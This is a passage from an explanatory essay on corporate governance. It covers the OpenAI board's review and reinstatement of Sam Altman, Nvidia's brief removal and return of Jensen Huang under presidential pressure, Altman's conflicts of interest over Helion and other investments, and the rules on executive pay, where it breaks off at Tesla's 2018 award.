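The new board set up a special committee, chaired by Taylor and Summers, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December. Neither Altman nor the directors who had left picked the lawyers. According to OpenAI, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board, its advisers and OpenAI's executives. Sutskever, by contrast, had not interviewed any of the people he named in his memo. WilmerHale could also examine problems that nobody had raised with the old board.

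On 8 March 2024, OpenAI published a few paragraphs summarising WilmerHale's findings. The firm found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors had led to his dismissal. The directors had acted on "an abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and hadn't foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale found that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

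That last finding does not clear Altman, because very little conduct obliges a board to dismiss its chief executive, and a board may dismiss him simply because it no longer trusts him. Outsiders most wanted to know whether Altman had misled his directors. WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement, which accused him of not being consistently candid, accurately gave the directors' reasons. That conclusion means the directors were honest about why they acted, but it leaves open whether they were right about him. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, pointed out that the summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust.

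According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the directors weren't acting on concerns about OpenAI's finances, how fast it was developing AI, whether its products were safe and secure, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. This should have ended speculation that the board had discovered a fraud or a dangerous new system. The finding seems slightly at odds with the directors' complaint about GPT-4's safety approvals, but they may have objected to what Altman told them about the approvals rather than to the product itself. The summary doesn't list his statements to the board among the concerns that WilmerHale ruled out.

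OpenAI has never published a full report. In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that WilmerHale had delivered its findings orally, and that people disagreed about whether directors who joined later had heard them. Companies have an ordinary reason to keep such findings out of writing, since an opponent in a lawsuit may obtain them, and Elon Musk had first sued OpenAI eight days before OpenAI published its summary. But the lack of a written record makes future oversight harder. A director who joined OpenAI's board in 2026 and heard a new complaint about Altman's candour would want to know exactly what the old board had accused him of and what the lawyers had concluded. Market Basket's directors, by contrast, could produce a 36-page report when Arthur Demoulas challenged his dismissal in court.

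### Altman gets his seat back

After hearing the findings, the special committee recommended that the board endorse Altman's rehiring. The board then consisted of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. They expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, unanimously, and returned Altman to the board. (Gerut reported that Brockman rejoined it too, but OpenAI's announcement gives a seat only to Altman.)

D'Angelo's support is the best evidence that the review was more than a formality. He had voted to dismiss Altman and knew the complaints firsthand. But he had also helped to bring Altman back, so endorsing the decision meant endorsing his own change of mind.

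OpenAI announced three more directors the same day: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Altman had no vote when the board elected them. OpenAI's own executives had held three of the six board seats before the dismissal, but now held only one of seven. Any four of the six outsiders could dismiss Altman at a meeting without the vote of anyone who worked for him.

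The board also adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict of interest policy, created more committees, including one on mission and strategy, and opened an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline addresses a weakness from 2023, when the board's main sources were two executives who reported to Altman. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe the changes to the conflict policy, so an outsider can't tell whether it covers a decision about the chief executive's job or only his contracts and investments.

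### Eleven days at Nvidia

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies use, and ran it for 33 years. On 29 October 2026, the New York Times reported that US intelligence had linked him to a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, and that some officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. On 8 November, Huang admitted to an affair, and reports of others followed, including one with an executive who reported to him. Hanson notes in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback Hours After He Offers* that no public evidence has established that Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence.

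On 8 November Nvidia's board announced an investigation under a committee of independent directors. In the same statement, the board expressed confidence in Huang and wrote that it had "no reason to believe" anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. The board, which still included Huang, thus took a public position on the question its directors were about to investigate. The directors had good reason to calm investors, and they were describing only what they knew that day. Two days later the independent directors, acting without Huang, hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz.

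Huang resigned as president, chief executive and director on 11 November, so the board did not have to vote on dismissing him, and no argument arose over notice or a hearing. Nvidia announced the resignation the next day without giving a reason. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became the board's first chair.

Jones gave analysts a reason on 17 November, saying that Huang had resigned after disclosing personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. He added that the board had accepted the resignation unanimously and "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback*, reported that the board had hired a search firm and that Jones refused to take questions about the resignation. None of the eight analysts on the call asked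 about it. Huang had written on X that morning that he would be honoured to return if the board wanted him.

By then a campaign for Huang's return was well under way. According to *5 reasons Nvidia changed its mind about Jensen Huang* (Scribner, 2026), one petition drew more than 180,000 signatures, Elon Musk and other technology executives joined the campaign, and Nvidia's market value fell more than $2.5 trillion below its peak. The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia* adds that thousands of employees wanted him back, as OpenAI's employees had wanted Altman back.

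President Trump first proposed Tim Cook of Apple as Huang's replacement. Four days later he said he "would not mind" if Nvidia reinstated Huang, and by Sunday 22 November he was urging the board to do it. In *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, Mollman relays a report by the news site Semafor, based on an unnamed source, that Trump phoned into a board meeting to argue for Huang. The White House confirmed that Trump was "totally involved". The directors voted unanimously that evening to bring Huang back, and Nvidia announced it on Monday, eleven days after announcing his resignation.

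### The board's reasons and the government's assurance

Nvidia gave two main reasons in its announcement. After several discussions and meetings with Huang, the directors were satisfied with his candour and ability to lead. They were also confident, based on "input from senior levels of the United States government", that he posed no national security risk. Jones added that Huang was the right person for the job and that his return was in the best interests of stockholders, employees, partners and customers.

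The investigation was to continue, and Huang promised to cooperate. Nvidia had created a standing board committee on national security and export controls on 17 November, and it now planned to hire a chief compliance officer who would report to the board's governance committee. That reporting line is valuable because an officer whose job depended on Huang would be badly placed to investigate him.

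Peter Kahl, a governance writer, objects in *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal* (2026) that these reasons don't match the ones Jones had given for Huang's departure. Kahl points out that Huang left over his conduct and came back because he wasn't a security risk, which nobody on the board had said he was. The board never explained whether it had changed its view of the conduct or why the conduct no longer mattered. The reference to candour may be a partial answer, since directors who felt deceived might forgive a chief executive who then told them everything. But Nvidia didn't describe what Huang told the directors or how anyone checked it.

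The directors had a good reason to ask the government about national security, because no private law firm can see everything that intelligence agencies know. Trump told CNBC that the directors had asked for assurance and that his administration had given it, "at least with everything we know" (Tangermann, 2026, *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting*). According to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026), Trump also cited the attorney general's assurance that officials had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. He urged Nvidia to continue investigating export compliance.

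The officials who gave the assurance worked for a president who was campaigning for Huang's reinstatement. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* describes a weekend of strategising by administration officials who offered Nvidia assurances. Only a week earlier, the Justice and Commerce departments had confirmed that they were criminally investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia didn't name the officials or publish what they said. A written assessment from intelligence officials who had no part in the campaign would have been worth much more.

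Outsiders cannot tell whether the directors agreed with Trump or gave in to him. Trump said that "the board decided to do what we wanted to do", according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers* (2026). A board is allowed to consider what a president can do to its company, especially when the company needs his government's permission to sell chips abroad. But it may not simply carry out his wishes, because it owes a duty of loyalty to the company and its shareholders. The law professor Jeffrey Gordon calls this kind of intervention "Presidentialism". The Business Times warns that it particularly benefits chief executives close to Trump, because it can insulate them from their boards.

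### Did Huang's return serve Nvidia's shareholders?

*Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares were up about 34% by midday on the Monday and that the rally lifted the S&P 500 by 5%. Some investors had feared that Huang's absence could weaken Nvidia's investments in other AI companies and hurt the businesses that depend on them. Others doubted that Kress could match his technical skill. Eight days earlier, the investment manager Dan Ives had seen "no chance" of Huang's return. He now said that the board had known it had no choice.

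For an ordinary company this is a very strong argument. Nvidia's directors work for its shareholders, who plainly expected to be richer with Huang in charge. But the size of the jump probably overstates his personal value. The $2.5 trillion fall is measured from Nvidia's peak, so it reflects alarm about the scandal and the investigations as well as his departure. Some of the recovery may have been relief that the president was on Nvidia's side. The business was also doing well. Quarterly revenue had roughly doubled in a year to a record $115.8 billion, and the shares rose nearly 5% in late trading on the evening that Jones ruled out Huang's return.

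The share price is also a poor guide to harm suffered by people who don't own shares. If Nvidia's chips were reaching China illegally, shareholders might profit from the sales until someone caught the company.

The critics in *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne, mostly worried about what Huang would learn from his return. Peter Cohan of Babson College thought Huang had now learned that he could do anything he wanted. Kathleen Day of Johns Hopkins called it "crazy" to bring back someone who had hurt the company's reputation, and said shareholders should demand a new board. Nada Kakabadse of Henley Business School would limit directors to eight years because she thinks they stop being independent after that. Three of Nvidia's ten directors, including Jones, joined in 1993.

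Jones held about seven million Nvidia shares in June, worth around $1.5 billion, according to YAC News' *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before investigating Jensen Huang* (2026). A price rise of a third would have made him hundreds of millions of dollars. This doesn't make him an interested director, because every shareholder gained in proportion, but it gives him a strong reason to care about the company's value and a weaker reason to press an investigation that might lower it.

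A shareholder who sued over the reinstatement would have little chance of winning. The chief executive did not vote on his own return, the directors who voted were unanimous, and a court would presume that they had acted in good faith. The shareholder would also find it hard to prove a loss, because the shares rose by a third that day.

Kahl's main criticism holds even if the board was right to bring Huang back. A board is supposed to plan for its chief executive's departure. Nvidia's directors had known for 33 years that Huang would leave one day, yet they had to hire a search firm when he did. By making him so hard to replace, they had weakened their power to discipline him long before anyone reported an affair.

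### Inquiries that finish after the decision

Both boards agreed to rehire their chief executive before they had the results of an inquiry into him.

| | OpenAI, 2023–24 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged him | The old board agreed to rehire him; two new directors and D'Angelo confirmed it | The directors who had accepted his resignation |
| Who chose the judges | The old board, from people Altman would accept | Shareholders, in elections held while Huang ran the company |
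| What inquiry the board made | WilmerHale began after the deal to rehire him and finished before he rejoined the board | Wachtell began before he resigned and was still working when he got back both job and seat |
| What the company published | A short summary of findings | The board's reasons, but no findings so far |
| Who applied outside pressure | Staff, investors and Microsoft | The president, investors, technology executives and staff |

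Nvidia's inquiry began better than OpenAI's because the independent directors hired the lawyers while Huang was still in office and no deal for his return existed. But it is unclear how independent it can remain. YAC News reported on 13 November that Nvidia hadn't said who had set the scope of Kim's work, which directors were overseeing him, or whether it would publish his findings. Kahl adds that Nvidia hasn't said whether the inquiry covers the conduct that Jones gave as the reason for Huang's departure.

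The inquiry's results may not matter much, because Kahl doubts that the directors could realistically remove Huang again after a presidential campaign and a huge rise in the share price. He quotes Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, who said the board was choosing to "roll the dice" on what the inquiry finds. If Kim's report is bad for Huang, the same directors will have to either ignore it or admit that they brought him back too soon.

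Outside bodies may find out more than the board does. The Securities and Exchange Commission is reportedly examining whether Nvidia misled investors, and California's attorney general has also opened an investigation. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang apologised for falling short of the company's standards and said he now believes that people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (PBS News, 2026, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Newsweek reported that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

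OpenAI did better than Nvidia by keeping Altman off the board until the review was finished. For more than three months, he had no vote on new directors and no director's right to the board's papers. Nvidia gave Huang his job and his board seat back at the same time. As a director, he can again ask for company records, although Delaware law lets an openly formed committee keep its legal advice from him. Investors wanted him to run the company, which he could have done without being a director, so Nvidia could have made him chief executive and left the seat empty until Kim reported.

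Nvidia could also have asked Huang to sign an advance resignation from the board, to take effect if the committee found that he had broken specified rules or lied to the directors. An employment contract could end his job on the same conditions. The board would then have set the grounds for his removal before it knew the findings, and would not have needed the courage to dismiss him again. He had just written that he owned his mistakes completely and would cooperate with the investigation, so refusing would have been awkward.

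## Deals with companies the chief executive owns

Sam Altman owns roughly a third of Helion Energy, which is trying to generate electricity by nuclear fusion. OpenAI needs huge amounts of electricity and has signed two agreements that could lead it to buy some from Helion. Altman is therefore in almost the same position as Ines Holm, who owns 30% of the supplier that may rent her company a data centre. Unlike Holm, who has only one such stake, Altman has invested in hundreds of startups.

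Much of what the public knows about these deals comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation published in April 2026 and from Altman's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May, when Elon Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned him about them.

### A third of a fusion company

Altman was friends with Helion's founders, and testified that he first invested in 2015. He became its chairman that year, according to GeekWire, shortly after recruiting the company into Y Combinator's startup programme. In 2021, two years after becoming OpenAI's chief executive, he put $375 million into a $500 million funding round. His stake was worth about $1.65 billion at the end of 2025, according to documents in the lawsuit. Helion has no revenue, and no company has yet shown that fusion can produce commercially viable power.

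In late 2022 Altman asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that Altman and Greg Brockman had both disclosed their interests in Helion and did not vote, but that she found the proposed energy contract "super out of left field" and a "major bet on a speculative technology", as Local News Matters (2026) reported. Zilis has four children with Musk, so she wasn't a neutral witness, but her testimony about the disclosures is easier to believe because it helped Altman's side.

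OpenAI signed its first agreement with Helion in 2024. By then Adam D'Angelo was the only outside director left from the board that had heard the original proposal. Altman told the court the agreement gave OpenAI a chance to buy power in the future. He said he was "recused from it on both sides" and didn't sign it.

Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) summarises the Journal's account of Altman's next proposal, which was for OpenAI to supply about half of the $1 billion Helion hoped to raise. Helion was running low on cash and had fallen behind on its promises to demonstrate a breakthrough. The deal would have valued it at about $35 billion, over six times its last valuation by investors.

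At that price, $500 million would have bought less than 1.5% of Helion. But investors would then have valued Altman's existing shares at the same price, raising his stake from about $1.65 billion to more than $10 billion. He stood to gain about $17 for every dollar OpenAI invested, compared with the thirty cents at most that Holm's stake gains for every dollar her company overpays her supplier. Altman's gain would have been only on paper, since he could hardly have sold so many shares at that price.

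OpenAI declined to invest. Helion then lowered its fundraising target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion. At the $35 billion valuation, OpenAI would have paid more than twice as much for the same share of the company. The lower valuation doesn't prove that $35 billion was too high, because losing OpenAI as an investor made Helion less attractive to others.

Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, while Helion and OpenAI were discussing a larger power deal. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board* quotes him saying he would "still be recused from negotiations" because of his financial interest, but leaving would make governance easier for both companies. The talks reportedly covered an initial 12.5% of Helion's future output, with 5 gigawatts by 2030. OpenAI ended up with the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035, about the output of 25 Hoover Dams.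 Altman testified that he knew OpenAI had made a second agreement that March but wasn't familiar with its details.

OpenAI has never bought or received any power from Helion, but Helion's owners can still benefit from the 50-gigawatt contract because the company has cited it in talks with prospective investors. In June 2026 Thrive Capital, an important OpenAI investor with close ties to Altman, put money into Helion at a valuation of $15.5 billion. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese article about Altman's investments, puts his Helion stake after that round at $4.1 billion or more. OpenAI's contract made Helion easier to sell to investors, though Thrive may simply think Helion is a good investment.

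### What Altman meant by recusal

Molo asked Altman what his recusal had meant in practice, and Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", which are the last steps of a deal. The IRS model policy and the other guidance on recusal address several earlier steps.

| Step | What Altman did about Helion |
|---|---|
| Disclosing the stake | Told the board, according to Zilis |
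| Proposing a deal | Proposed both the power contract and the $500 million investment |
| Arguing for it | Vouched for Helion to the board in 2022 |
| Negotiating | Stayed out, by his own account |
| Keeping away from the staff's work | Ran the company whose employees assessed his proposal |
| Deciding | Did not vote, and did not sign the 2024 agreement |

The chief executive did nothing wrong by proposing the power contract. OpenAI needs electricity, and Delaware's safe harbor can still protect a deal that an interested director proposed, if the directors who approve it know he proposed it.

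Vouching for Helion was more of a problem. Altman could properly have explained what Helion was building and answered questions before leaving the room. But OpenAI's directors depended on their chief executive to tell them what the company needed, and most of them were not energy experts. If he told them Helion was a good deal, he was giving the advice they most needed from someone else. The board could have hired an engineer with no stake in Helion for a second opinion.

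Recusal does not easily remove a chief executive's influence on employees. Altman took no part in formal decisions on Helion, according to Business Today, but staff knew that he wanted OpenAI to invest. Those who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology would work. Some stayed out of an internal Slack channel about the deal because they feared their messages might end up in court. That is a bad sign, since directors need frank written analysis most when a deal is doubtful. But OpenAI turned the investment down, so the doubts must have reached whoever made the decision.

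Altman also told the court that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes to securing energy and computing power, and he did that work while chairing Helion's board. Recusing himself only from conversations about Helion would not remove the conflict. For example, if he negotiated with a company that wanted to build gas plants for OpenAI and the talks failed, OpenAI would need Helion more. To be fully recused, he would have to let others handle any energy contract that could affect how much OpenAI relies on Helion.

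Altman also asked SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal personally, which surprised some of his staff. OpenAI wasn't a party to the deal, so its board had no vote and Altman had no OpenAI decision to withdraw from. But SoftBank had an obvious reason to please the head of a company it was investing in. A conflict policy would have to cover this kind of request separately, for example by forbidding the chief executive to raise money for his own companies from OpenAI's investors without the board's permission.

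### Reddit, Cerebras and other deals

In court, Molo showed a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman had invested. His stakes were worth more than $2 billion in total at the end of 2025. After Helion, the largest were $633 million in Stripe, which makes payment software, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which is working on anti-ageing drugs. By then he had sold his shares in the social media site Reddit.

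Altman's shares in Reddit were worth over $600 million on its first day of trading in 2024, according to Reuters. That May, OpenAI agreed a content partnership with Reddit, which GeekWire describes as a $200 million data deal. Altman helped negotiate it. He testified that the deal grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he had the most context. Other people were in the room with him, and the board was to approve any final terms. He called this arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

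Most people wouldn't call the arrangement a recusal, since Altman was negotiating. It may still have been lawful, because Delaware law accepts informed approval by disinterested directors. But a board that sees only the final terms can't tell whether a negotiator with no Reddit shares would have got a lower price. The directors could have used Altman's knowledge by having him brief another negotiator.

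Cerebras, which makes AI chips, is a much weaker case against Altman. OpenAI has a $10 billion computing deal with the company, but his stake was worth only $3.2 million. Wallstreetcn claims its value rose more than sixfold in the following six months. Even at $20 million, it would be about half a percent of his fortune, which Forbes puts at $4 billion. He should disclose a stake like that, and he could easily sell it, but it is unlikely to have swayed him.

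Altman helped found Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup, and sits on its board but has no equity in it. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was backing the company. Altman can't profit from a rise in Merge Labs' share price, but as a director he owes loyalty to both Merge Labs and OpenAI. The man the Charity Commission describes, who sat on the boards of two care-home charities, had the same kind of conflict.

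Altman also testified in court that he had temporarily held legal control of the OpenAI Startup Fund because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and anyone else would have faced tax problems (Lopatto and Field, 2026). That explanation is reasonable, and he could have given it to the directors before they found out about his role and began to wonder what else they didn't know.

Family investments can create conflicts too. In summer 2025 Altman approached Stoke Space, a rocket maker, about OpenAI buying it or taking a controlling stake. His husband had invested in Stoke through the couple's family office. People close to OpenAI later said the talks were no longer active.

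### Brockman's stakes

When a chief executive recuses himself, the obvious stand-in is the next most senior executive. At OpenAI that is Greg Brockman, the president, who has invested in some of the same companies as the chief executive. *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* lists among his holdings Cerebras, Helion and the data-centre company CoreWeave, all of which have signed major partnerships with OpenAI. He owned Cerebras shares at various times when OpenAI was discussing whether to buy the company.

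Brockman also has a financial tie to Altman himself, a $10 million stake in Altman's family office that he received as part of his pay early in OpenAI's history. Musk's adviser Jared Birchall warned in an email that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam as a result", according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman*. When asked at the trial whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that." He and Altman told Musk about the arrangement in 2017, when Musk asked.

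Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* reports that Brockman still holds a percentage of the family fund. That tie alone might count against him under Delaware's test for disinterested directors. Even if it didn't, his own stake in Helion would be a reason to exclude him from a decision on Helion.

However, Brockman's OpenAI shares are worth nearly $30 billion, which gives him a strong reason to protect OpenAI. If OpenAI had invested $500 million in Helion and lost it all, his share of the loss would have been about $18 million at OpenAI's spring 2026 valuation of roughly $850 billion. Whether he is a safe substitute for Altman depends on how much of the other company he owns, so the board needs to know his stake before it lets him step in.

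### The case for Altman and the board

Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, testified on 11 May 2026 that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies. Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin (2026) also report in *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO* that Altman recused himself from the recent discussions with Helion. Taylor's testimony carries some weight because he led the special committee that reviewed Altman's dismissal and knows what Altman has told the board since. It doesn't cover the period before November 2023, when the directors who dismissed Altman complained that he had told them too little about his investments.

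After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board set up an audit committee to review directors' and officers' conflicts. A committee like this should handle deals with companies the chief executive owns. But OpenAI hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee reviews a deal when Altman proposes it or only when the terms are ready.

Altman's defenders can also point out that he first invested in Helion around the time OpenAI was founded, so he didn't buy those shares because he knew OpenAI would sign a contract. This is a better defense against a charge of insider dealing than against a charge of bias, since an old stake rises in value just as much as a new one. It also doesn't apply to the $375 million he invested in 2021, about a year before he brought Helion to OpenAI's board.

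Unlike most founders, Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, which makes his conflict of interest worse in related-party deals. A chief executive who owns 10% of his company loses ten cents of every dollar it overpays. Altman loses almost nothing if OpenAI overpays Helion, and he owns about a third of Helion. Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reports that he admitted at the trial to a small indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator's investment. With no direct equity and a salary of $66,000 in 2024, he can still reasonably say that he didn't take the job to get rich.

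Overpaying for Helion would serve neither OpenAI's investors nor its mission. Sam Altman might respond that OpenAI's chief executive shouldn't be thinking mainly about its value. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told Vanity Fair in October 2026 that OpenAI's mission would come before its share price, and that if the price dropped, "then it falls". That is a good answer to people who want him to put profit first, but it wouldn't justify overpaying for Helion.

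The best evidence in the board's favor is that OpenAI refused to invest $500 million in Helion even though its chief executive wanted it to. Microsoft, which has its own engineers and lawyers, has also agreed to buy electricity from Helion's first plant from 2028. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest investors, so it isn't a complete outsider, but its contract suggests that a sensible buyer could want Helion's power without owning a stake in the company.

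### Congress, the states and the court

On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman that the committee was investigating whether people use nonprofits' money to inflate the value of companies in which insiders have a stake (House Oversight Committee, 2026). He asked for a briefing from an OpenAI legal officer and for all documents since 2015 on the audit committee and the conflict policies, by 22 May. The letter does not demand testimony from Altman, although The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reported that Comer had demanded it.

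Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share offerings. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing" and asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely before it sold shares to the public. They argued that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" because OpenAI would quickly join the indexes that many funds track (Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026)).

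According to Columbia Gorge News, the attorneys general want OpenAI to disclose all of Altman's direct and indirect investments in companies that do or may do business with it. They also want OpenAI to list every deal he proposed that would benefit those companies and explain how the board handled each one. They also asked about the reasons for his dismissal in 2023 and the controls on his conflicts after the share sale. The list of proposals would be the most useful, because ordinary disclosure covers the deals a company makes and would miss the proposed $500 million investment that OpenAI didn't make.

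The SEC declined to comment on the letter. The attorneys general had only asked the SEC to look closely, and neither they nor Reuters reported that it had opened a case, although Wallstreetcn wrote in June that the SEC was investigating.

Most of the important facts come from Altman's own testimony and from financial records, so they don't depend on the critics' motives. Politics may still explain some of this attention. Comer supported Musk's work for the Trump administration, and Musk runs a rival AI business. Musk's own companies also do deals with one another.

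In June 2026, OpenAI confidentially filed preliminary papers for an initial public offering (ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026)). It has since delayed the offering to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It must publish the papers before selling shares, and they should describe its significant deals with companies linked to Altman.

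No court has decided whether Altman's recusals were adequate or whether he broke any duty over these investments. *Musk v. Altman* might have produced a ruling, because Musk's complaint accused Altman of self-dealing and gave Helion as an example, according to Wieder's *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*. Musk sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. But an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims.

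### Directors who resigned instead

Other OpenAI directors left the board over conflicts of interest. Holden Karnofsky resigned in autumn 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Reid Hoffman stepped down in January 2023, citing possible conflicts with his investments. Loeber gives these as the official reasons. However, a reader commenting under his article, citing the news site Semafor, claims that Altman forced Hoffman out.

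Karnofsky could hardly have managed his conflict by recusing himself. A director whose wife is building a competitor has a conflict whenever the board discusses research, hiring, prices or strategy, which is most of the time. If he left the room for all of those discussions, he couldn't do his job as a director. A stake in one supplier is normally easier to handle, because most board decisions don't involve the supplier.

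Losing a chief executive also harms a company much more than losing an outside director. OpenAI could replace Karnofsky with another outsider, but when it dismissed Altman, nearly all its staff threatened to leave. That is a good reason to look for a remedy short of resignation, but it doesn't reduce Altman's conflict. He also has far more influence over what OpenAI buys than Karnofsky or Hoffman ever had.

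### Lip-Bu Tan at Intel

The chipmaker Intel faced a similar problem when it made Lip-Bu Tan its chief executive in March 2025. Tan had been a venture capitalist for decades and had stakes in hundreds of technology companies. Intel let him keep his venture capital interests but had him buy $25 million of its shares. That gave him something to lose if Intel overpaid for a company he had a stake in, though not much compared with what he might gain from the sale.

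In August 2025, President Trump called Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, "highly conflicted" over his investments in Chinese companies and demanded his resignation, then softened after meeting him. In December, Reuters reported that Tan had suggested Intel buy Rivos, a chip startup he chaired, and that Intel's directors had objected because of his conflict. If that account is right, the board dealt with the conflict before employees had to assess a deal their chief executive wanted. Tan's investments still put Intel in an awkward position, because it has most reason to be careful about buying the startups he knows best.

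### When should he have to sell?

Wallstreetcn reports that the Journal identified more than 80 companies in Altman's portfolio, at least ten of which had made or were negotiating deals with OpenAI. An audit committee could probably handle ten conflicts one at a time if it had a full and current list of his investments. The size of a stake and how close the business is to his main work matter more than the number of conflicts. His stake in Helion is a serious problem, and a bigger one than ten holdings like the one in Cerebras would be, because it accounts for a large part of his wealth and Helion sells something he spends much of his time trying to buy.

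A blind trust would do little to remove this conflict. An independent trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what has been bought or sold. This works well for shares in large listed companies, because the owner soon stops knowing what he has. But Altman would know that the trust held a third of Helion until someone told him it had sold, and a sale that large would be hard to keep quiet. American ethics rules for federal officials address this problem by treating the assets an official puts into a blind trust as a conflict until the trustee has sold them.

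Selling Altman's stake in Helion would end the conflict, but it would be expensive. Few investors could buy several billion dollars' worth of shares in a private company with no revenue, and they would want a discount. They might also take the sale as a sign that he had lost faith in fusion. Company executives can't postpone the capital gains tax, as federal officials who have to sell can. Altman has pledged startup shares as security for a credit line from JPMorgan, so if Helion shares are among them, he might need the bank's consent. Until he sold, he would have even more reason to want good news about Helion, so OpenAI should make no new agreement with it in the meantime.

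A less drastic remedy would be for Altman to keep his Helion shares but agree to pay OpenAI's nonprofit whatever they gained from a deal with OpenAI. It would be hard to work out how much of any rise in their value came from OpenAI's contract and how much from progress in Helion's laboratory. A simpler rule would be for him to give up all gains above an agreed price for as long as OpenAI was a customer, but he might fairly object that he took the risk on Helion years before OpenAI wanted its power.

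Future investments are easier to deal with. Business Today notes that the boards of public companies typically restrict their top executives' outside investments. OpenAI could forbid its chief executive to invest in companies that sell energy, chips or data centres, or that are likely to seek money from OpenAI. He would lose a few opportunities, but the board would have fewer conflicts to manage. If OpenAI had made this rule when Altman became chief executive in 2019, he couldn't have put $375 million into Helion two years later.

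## Setting the chief executive's pay, and founders who control the votes

American stock exchanges regulate a chief executive's pay more strictly than Delaware law regulates his company's deals with his other businesses. Nasdaq, which lists Tesla and Nvidia, requires a compensation committee of at least two directors, all independent. The committee's charter must bar the chief executive from the room while the committee deliberates or votes on his pay. If Nasdaq listed Ines Holm's company, she would have to leave during the debate on her bonus, although Delaware law would let her stay for the debate on her supplier's contract.

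The listing manual of the NYSE, the other big American exchange, requires a committee made up entirely of independent directors. The committee sets the chief executive's goals, judges his results and decides his pay, either alone or with the other independent directors. It may also discuss his pay with the whole board, which usually includes him. The manual doesn't expressly bar him from these discussions, so he may hear the arguments and make his own, but he can't vote.

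A compensation committee usually hires a consultant to compare the chief executive's pay with pay at similar companies. Under the NYSE manual, it should also consider the company's performance and what he received in past years. Before choosing an adviser, the committee must consider the adviser's other work for the company and ties to its executives, but it may still hire one who isn't independent. Neither the NYSE nor Nasdaq requires this check for in-house lawyers, even though these lawyers normally work for the chief executive. At Tesla, in-house lawyers did much of the work on its chief executive's pay.

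### Tesla's 2018 award

In January 2018 Tesla's board offered Elon Musk stock options in twelve blocks, each covering 1% of the company's shares. Musk would earn a block each time Tesla added $50 billion to its market value and met a target for revenue or adjusted profit. The whole award could be worth $55.8 billion, which McCormick (2024), in *Tornetta v. Musk*, put at 250 times the median award at comparable companies and more than 33 times Musk's previous award. Tesla had met all the milestones by early 2023, as Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues (2025) note in *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s 2018 Pay Package*.

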